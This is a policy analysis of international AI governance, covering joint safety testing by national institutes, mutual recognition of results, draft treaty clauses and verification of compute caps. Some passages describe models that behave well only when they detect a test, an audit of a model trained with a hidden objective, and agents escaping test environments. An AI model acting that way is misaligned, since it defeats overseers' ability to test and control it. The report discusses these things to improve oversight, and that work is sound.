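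Scores on a reading test differed because the testers deliberately chose different methods. The American testers wrote detailed instructions and let the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain, where testers also gave it no worked examples. If a treaty set a limit of 80 on a test of some dangerous ability, the same differences in scores would put the model over the limit in Washington and under it in London. Institutes therefore need to agree on how much effort to put into getting the best performance out of a model.

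The higher American score also illustrates why testing methods can be sensitive, since techniques that improve a model's test results often make it more capable in use too. That hardly matters for reading comprehension, but the prompts and tools that reveal a model's full ability to find software flaws would also help an attacker. Rivals could still exchange advice on recording settings, repeating tests and scoring answers without sharing their most effective prompts. Canada's institute recommends a similar approach, which it calls "selective disclosure".

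In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise to test how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network also wanted to compare how AI systems and humans judge the answers.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. One model behaved safely in at most 57 per cent of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35 per cent. In an earlier exercise that tested conversations, the highest rates were about 99 per cent. The two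 exercises also used different models and topics, so the lower rates are only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

Two further AI models judged the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the reviewers. In a separate set of hacking tests, faults in the simulated computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed. More capable agents would probably have worked around the faults, but some of these failures may have made the agents look less able than they were. Both kinds of error make a model look safer than it is, which is more dangerous for other countries that rely on the result than making it look less safe.

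### What governments can get from developers

A government can share only what its testers can learn. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) emphasise in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies provide their models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to help the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards, but it is not asking for mandatory rules.

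American testing is voluntary too. The US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that its staff could measure what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

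President Trump created a second route on 2 June by signing the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", with the help of a classified test of its hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

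Tanner and colleagues observe that the order does not give an evaluative purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models, or explain how the scheme relates to CAISI's work. The administration finished the detailed framework by August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts about whether CAISI could keep publishing its own findings.

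Companies may feel less free to refuse than the text implies. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that developers needed government approval for their lists of early users, although a White House official said participation was voluntary. A voluntary scheme is still a weak basis for promises to other states.

The EU can promise more because its AI Act imposes legal duties on developers. A company that sells in Europe one of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand access to a model, and can test it itself if the developer's information is inadequate. Under an EU code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply, developers should also bring in outside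 evaluators unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

GCSP reports that a Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, a consultancy, requires tests for extreme risks before release, though this is the laboratory's own policy rather than a law. According to Delo, officials from two Chinese agencies have also visited developers to discuss limiting the release of their most advanced models. The government may therefore be able to get information that its formal rules do not yet require developers to provide.

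### Should one pass be enough?

Suppose that two states, Alder and Birch, each test AI models for safety. Alder's test misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and Birch's misses 20 per cent. The two states agree that a model may be sold in both countries if it passes either test. A developer with a dangerous model can then choose Birch's test, so the miss rate for models sold in Alder rises from 10 to 20 per cent and the agreement makes Alder less safe.

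The result is worse if the developer can try one test after failing the other. Ninety per cent of dangerous models fail Alder's test and, if the tests' errors are independent, 80 per cent of those also fail Birch's, so 28 per cent pass at least one. The agreement should therefore require the institutes to tell each other about every failure, and to treat a failure in one country as a failure in both until they have resolved it.

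If a model must pass both tests and their errors are independent, the miss rate falls to 10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent. But the tests may miss the same models. If every dangerous model that gets past Alder's test also gets past Birch's, the miss rate is 10 per cent, the same as with Alder's test alone.

When institutes use the same questions and scoring software in joint exercises, their results become easier to compare, but their mistakes probably become more alike. They could run one common test for comparison, while each also designs its own test and keeps it secret from the others.

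Requiring a model to pass both tests also causes more false alarms. If each test wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models, up to 10 per cent of safe models will fail at least one. States might accept that for models close to a dangerous threshold and require only one pass for the rest.

Nobody knows the real miss rates, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous models. Institutes could estimate them by training a model with a hidden fault and seeing who finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective. The fourth team failed, and it was the only one that could not examine the model's weights and training data. Four teams and one model are too few for a reliable miss rate, but governments could repeat the exercise before they accept each other's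 results.

### Certifying regulators instead of models

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and eleven co-authors propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, so states would not need to compare tests of individual models. The organization would set minimum standards for supervising AI developers and check whether each state applied them. National regulators would continue to license and inspect domestic companies.

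Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Trager and his co-authors suggest making both bans a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading freely with uncertified states could lose its own certificate. The restrictions would work like the penalty on outsiders in Nordhaus's climate club.

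The proposal borrows from ICAO's audits of aviation regulators and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund in 2021, estimated that being on the task force's "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

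A big advantage is that foreign auditors would rarely need to see a model. They could examine a regulator's laws, staff, budget and past decisions, which contain fewer commercial secrets. The disadvantage is that a careful developer in an uncertified state would suffer for its regulator's faults, as well-run airlines sometimes do. But this would also give the developer a reason to lobby for better regulation.

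The import ban would be hard to enforce on ordinary goods. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Members could restrict the ban to AI services and to products that contain a model, such as self-driving cars. This would weaken the penalty but make the ban enforceable.

Trade law can allow a country to make imports conditional on certification. Under a 1989 law, the United States barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the law, partly because American officials had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not with others. In 2001, the Appellate Body accepted a revised version, which let countries use different methods to protect turtles if these were comparably effective. An AI certificate would be more likely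 to survive a WTO challenge if any state could apply for it and different laws could satisfy the same standard.

Powerful states might still escape the penalties. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but did not put it on the grey list. An AI organisation would be similarly tempted to spare the United States, since its members would want to keep using American models.

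It is also unclear which states would qualify today. If the minimum standard required a regulator to have legal power to demand tests before release, neither Britain nor the US federal government would qualify. Trager and his co-authors expected the scheme to develop as states came to agree on risks and standards. The founders could start with the duty to report serious incidents, which more governments may be ready to impose. The proposal excludes military AI, which makes it easier to accept but leaves some of the most dangerous systems uncovered.

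### Letting foreign testers in

A developer can give outside testers very different amounts of access. The least intrusive option is to let them send questions to the model on the developer's servers, as customers do. The developer can also remove the model's safeguards, show testers its recorded reasoning, or let them examine its weights. An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that testers who can only send questions may miss a hidden fault.

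The developer mainly fears that someone will copy the weights or learn how it trained the model. Testers could therefore work at the developer's site, on its machines, and take away only a written report that the developer has checked for trade secrets. The developer should not be able to remove a finding about danger just because it is embarrassing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar practice called managed access, which lets the host of an inspection cover equipment and put away papers unrelated to the treaty.

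The developer's government has to agree too. In September, the US government kept new models from Britain's institute because it wanted American officials to check first that the models were secure, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Access was restored in October. When asked whether it would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

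A written agreement could give each government a fixed period for its tests. Under the June order, American officials may have a model for 30 days before other trusted partners get it, so a foreign institute that had to wait might begin testing shortly before the public release. In the 2024 pilot, three institutes needed parts of two months to run and reconcile a few well-known tests. They were still learning and would now be faster, but a partner with only a few days could do little more than repeat what others had done. Both governments could instead test at the same time, after American officials complete a short security check.

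Test results can also help a rival. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to attackers until the developer has fixed the problem. Competitors who hear that a model can do something difficult learn that it is possible. Allies might share full results after giving the developer time to fix any problems. The United States and China could begin by telling each other only whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. Neither could verify the other's answer, so these disclosures would be useful mainly as warnings.

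### Keeping the tests useful

The institutes thought that two of the three benchmarks in their 2024 pilot were probably saturated, meaning that leading models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. A treaty that named particular tests would soon have the same problem. A better treaty would name the dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and let a technical committee choose the tests and replace them when necessary.

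Secret test questions stay useful for longer, because developers cannot train models on them, deliberately or by accident. But a foreign government may not trust a test it has never seen. The institutes could publish some sample questions, let close partners inspect the rest, and replace any that leak. Each result should also expire after a few months. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wanted continuous assessment, because models keep changing after release.

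A harder problem is that a model can behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Suppose an agent would misuse customers' passwords in 10 per cent of real jobs, but detects half of its tests and behaves well in those. Testers will find the fault in only 5 per cent of their trials. A second institute that repeats the test in the same artificial setting will probably get the same wrong answer.

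After the third joint exercise, the participating institutes recommended realistic tasks and tools to reduce this risk. They also found that an agent's recorded reasoning could reveal unsafe intentions even when the agent did no harm. But greater realism can be dangerous if agents escape from the test, as those that hacked Hugging Face did. In October, around 400 scientists called for developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Institutes could jointly fund a convincing copy of the internet for such tests, which would be cheaper than each building its own.

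They should also compare test results with what models do after release. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers could give institutes records of how their agents behave in everyday work, with customers' private details removed.

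## How can an agreement be written to add members, tighten duties and end?

Besides commitments on chips or testing, an agreement needs rules for who may join, when it takes effect, how its duties can change and how a member can leave. Treaty lawyers call most of these rules "final clauses" because they usually come at the end of the text. They determine much of the order in which the agreement develops, since a state that can block a step can demand something in return for allowing it.

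### Joining and starting

An agreement can let any state that accepts the duties join (open accession) or let the members choose whom to admit (invited accession). The Council of Europe's AI convention uses invitations for countries outside the organisation that did not help to negotiate it, and every existing party must consent. One party could therefore keep out a rival for reasons unrelated to AI. An agreement's founders could limit this by publishing entry conditions, such as declaring data centres and admitting inspectors, and letting members vote only on whether an applicant has met them.

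A critical-mass clause could delay an agreement's duties until its parties hold a stated share of the world's compute. Suppose the United States has 75 per cent, China 15, the EU 5 and all other states together 5.

| Share required | Smallest group that meets it | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | The United States | The United States |
| 90% | The United States and China | Either of them |
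| 95% | Both, plus either the EU or all the other states | The United States or China |
| 96% | Both, plus the EU and a few others | The United States, China or the EU |

Under a two-thirds clause, China cannot delay the agreement's start, but the United States has no assurance that China will join. If Washington ratified first, it could end up sharing its duties with only a few states that have hardly any chips. Under a 90 per cent clause, neither power is bound until both have ratified, so either can safely ratify first.

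The drawback of a 90 per cent clause is that it gives China the same veto as the United States with a fifth of the compute. Suppose the agreement is worth 40 to the United States if China takes part and 15 if it does not. With a two-thirds clause, the agreement can go ahead without China, so the United States would offer China at most the difference, 25, to join. With a 90 per cent clause, there is no agreement without China, so the United States would offer up to 40.

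The choice of data can also change who has a veto. On Epoch AI's newer estimates, the United States and China would together fall 8 points short of 90 percent, while all countries except China would together just about reach it. China would therefore lose its veto even if it had as many chips as before. Drafters should name a source and a year in the agreement, as the ozone negotiators did when they used 1986 consumption.

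### Duties that depend on other states

Some states will accept a limit only while their rivals observe one too. In the London naval treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not signed by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. In 1938 the three raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, after Japan would not say what it was building. These "escalator" clauses let members respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty, but did nothing to stop the outsider.

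An AI treaty could similarly raise its cap on training if a non-member exceeded it. Members that already wanted a higher cap would have a reason to exaggerate what outsiders were doing, so a technical body should have to confirm that the non-member exceeded the cap before it is raised.

Breaches by members need a different rule. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach lets the other parties suspend or end a treaty if they all agree, and a state especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party may also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret training run might. These remedies are too drastic for a late report, so the treaty could set smaller penalties for smaller faults, such as holding back the next delivery of chips.

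### Three proposals

Scholefield and colleagues followed their review of treaty proposals with their own proposal in March 2025. It would require developers working above a compute threshold to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction and wants to halt its development. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Finke assumes a cap of that kind and asks how governments should relax it.

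| Clause | Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI's draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Audits above a compute threshold | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | A cap on training compute |
| Who decides | A network of safety institutes | The United States and China, each with a veto | The parties, on proposals from a new organisation |
| What changes the restrictions | A finding of unacceptable risk brings a pause | Agreement between the two powers, or a 30-day emergency order | Agreed conditions for safe development |

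Scholefield and colleagues' network would need a rule for inconclusive audits. In the proposals they review, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, whereas Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that it is dangerous. Since tests cannot yet certify safety, requiring evidence of safety would stop many projects, while requiring evidence of danger would let most of them continue. Negotiators could begin by requiring evidence of danger and switch to requiring evidence of safety as tests improve, without changing anything else in the treaty.

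Several of the reviewed proposals also have more than one threshold. Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The parties can tighten such a treaty by lowering a threshold.

MIRI's draft is much more detailed. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Each party would also have to give a new technical body a register of these chips and update the register at least every 90 days. It would have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval.

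An Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The head of the technical body could change the training thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A review conference would meet every three years.

MIRI's *Summary* covers all fifteen articles but describes none as dealing with accession or entry into force, so negotiators would still have to decide what event starts the 120-day period. The draft suggests a way to include Taiwan without its signature. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it could declare itself bound by the AI agreement in a similar way.

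The two council members could amend the treaty by themselves. Other parties could only make recommendations, and a state that disliked an amendment would have to accept it or leave. India or Japan would take a large risk by joining on those terms. A right to reject amendments that add new duties would make joining safer, although some members would then have lighter duties than others.

### States that stay outside

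In the conference version of the draft, published under the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they suggest that the United States and China could start alone if they used the time to bring in other countries.

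MIRI proposes attracting newcomers with supervised access to the members' computing clusters, technical help for poorer countries and cost-sharing by richer ones. The founders would do most of the early monitoring, when it costs most. Outsiders could not get advanced chips or the machines to make them, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services.

As a last resort, the draft also allows cyberattacks and military strikes on projects that seem to be heading for superintelligence, even in states that have not joined. Parties would agree not to retaliate. But a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that never signed it, and the UN Charter generally protects that state from attack. MIRI justifies the strikes as self-defence, but many governments do not accept that self-defence allows a strike before a threat is imminent. The United States and China are also very unlikely to bomb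 each other's data centres. Smaller states would reasonably conclude that the clause was meant for them, which would make their accession look less than voluntary.

### Relaxing the limits and leaving

MIRI's draft has no end date, and the council would have to agree before anyone could train larger models. Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider social harm. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

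When the parties disagree, MIRI's draft protects the more cautious state, while Finke's plan protects the less cautious one. Suppose the United States would resume larger training runs once experts put the risk of catastrophe below 5 per cent, and China only once they put it below 1 per cent. Under MIRI's draft, China could keep the cap in place until the estimate fell below 1 per cent. Under Finke's plan, the United States could refuse an extension after five years if the estimate was 4 per cent. The leading country would probably prefer Finke's plan, which makes it easier to sign, but the agreement could also lapse more easily.

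A fixed end date for the cap is simple to verify, but it has no connection to how dangerous AI will be by then. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could also spend the final year preparing their next training runs. Finke considers ending the cap after a period without AI incidents instead, but someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident, and a good record with weaker models proves little about stronger ones. Progress in safety research is a more accurate guide, though harder to judge. Finke cites a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days.

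States may want to leave before any of this is settled. Finke would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. His example is an outsider that has enough chips to reach the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that believed its security was at stake would be very unlikely to do so.

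The escalator clause would deal with Finke's case better than either notice period, because members could raise the cap together and keep their inspections. Without that clause, four months' notice seems more realistic than twelve, at least until members can prevent outsiders from getting so many chips.

An AI treaty should also state that the full notice period restarts if a country suspends its withdrawal and later resumes it. In 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal in 2003, it claimed to owe only the one remaining day.

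Drafters must also decide whether one member's departure ends the agreement for everyone. Japan's notice of withdrawal in December 1934 ended the Washington Naval Treaty for all parties two years later. An AI treaty could lapse if the remaining members held less than 90 per cent of compute. On the shares used above, it would survive the EU's departure, which would leave 95 per cent, but not China's, which would leave 85 per cent. The rule would reassure the United States that it would not stay bound if its main rival left, but it would also make China's threat to leave more powerful.

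### What inspectors can check now

The size of the cap determines how hard it is to verify. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If chips run at half that speed, a forbidden training run would take roughly this long:

| Size of cluster | To reach 10²⁴ FLOP | To reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 8 months |

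An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains how governments could find the chips. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually stand out in satellite images because of their size, heat and electrical substations. A state would need a site at least that large to break, within eight months, a cap of 10²⁶ operations, which was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. But a state could break MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations in under a month with a thousand chips, which draw about 700 kilowatts before cooling and could fit out of sight in a warehouse.

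To find smaller clusters, inspectors would have to compare each country's register with manufacturers' sales records, electricity data and the accounts of people who build data centres. This work can begin now, but the first results would be poor. Estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025 differ by more than a million chips, enough for over a thousand clusters of that size.

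Inspections can settle doubts about a particular building, because a large data centre is obvious from inside. Under MIRI's draft, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Because the council in MIRI's draft has only two members, the simplest correction would be to deny the suspected state a vote. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both powers use their own intelligence services.

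Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access while engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use. Governments could add location tracking to existing chips through software updates, but a determined state could probably defeat it.

Limits on research are the hardest to verify. MIRI's draft estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new training method, and the draft acknowledges that states may not notice.

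This suggests beginning with declarations and notice of large training runs, then adding a cap high enough for remote monitoring to help. The parties could lower the cap once inspectors have tested the registers, and limit research last. MIRI has a serious objection to delaying the research limits, because better algorithms would let developers do more under the same cap. But if governments cannot detect breaches, a research ban would hold back the most honest state the most. Until verification improves, the parties could instead lower the cap as algorithms advance, though each reduction would require closer inspection.

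### Must governments wait for a crisis?

MIRI's draft includes a hypothetical gradual path. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on powerful systems each year and announce large training runs in advance. They would accept binding limits only after testing verification together. Other countries could make voluntary disclosures early on, using the same reporting forms. So far, the United States and China have announced no exchange of data on chips or training.

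In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that steps like these will lead to strict limits in normal times. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when governments can no longer tolerate the consequences of inaction. The financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, led to new bank rules and a new Financial Stability Board. They attribute these reforms to harm to all the major powers, existing institutions, agreement about what had gone wrong, and authority held by a few.

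Other crises did less to strengthen international rules. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 disrupted British hospitals and led Britain to reorganise its response to such attacks, but it produced few international rules because no institution had the job of making them. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, but governments disputed its origin, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The agreement they later adopted omitted some important commitments and made others non-binding.

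A few cases cannot show that those four conditions are necessary, but they are useful warnings for AI. If a Chinese model damaged American hospitals, or an American model damaged Chinese ones, the two countries would probably quarrel as they did after COVID-19. The escapes by AI agents this summer alarmed many leaders, but the response was mostly declarations. MIRI has a further reason not to rely on a crisis, since it expects nobody would survive the worst one. It still thinks a near miss might create the political will its treaty lacks.

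Past crises also helped negotiators who had already started, as with the test ban and the ozone treaty. Governments may well accept strict limits on training only after a shock. Chip registers and notice of training runs are much smaller commitments, and governments that put them off until a crisis would have to negotiate a cap without knowing where the chips were.

Like Anton Leicht, Wilkinson and colleagues want leaders to have modular texts ready for a crisis. The 2016 amendment that added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, to the ozone treaty moved relatively quickly because an American-led draft had been ready for years. Wilkinson and colleagues would also add "red lines" that trigger agreed responses, give AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, and prepare procedures for shutting models down.

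A procedure for establishing what happened should come early on that list, because a dispute over blame could block everything else. Developers could keep records of their agents' actions for a fixed period, and each government could name experts to examine those records jointly after a serious incident. States could rehearse the procedure on a small accident that caused little embarrassment.

Ratification need not delay the first steps either. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it takes effect, as they did with the main world trade agreement from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995. If officials had a draft register and trained inspectors ready, leaders could start the chip count within days of a crisis and negotiate the level of the cap later.
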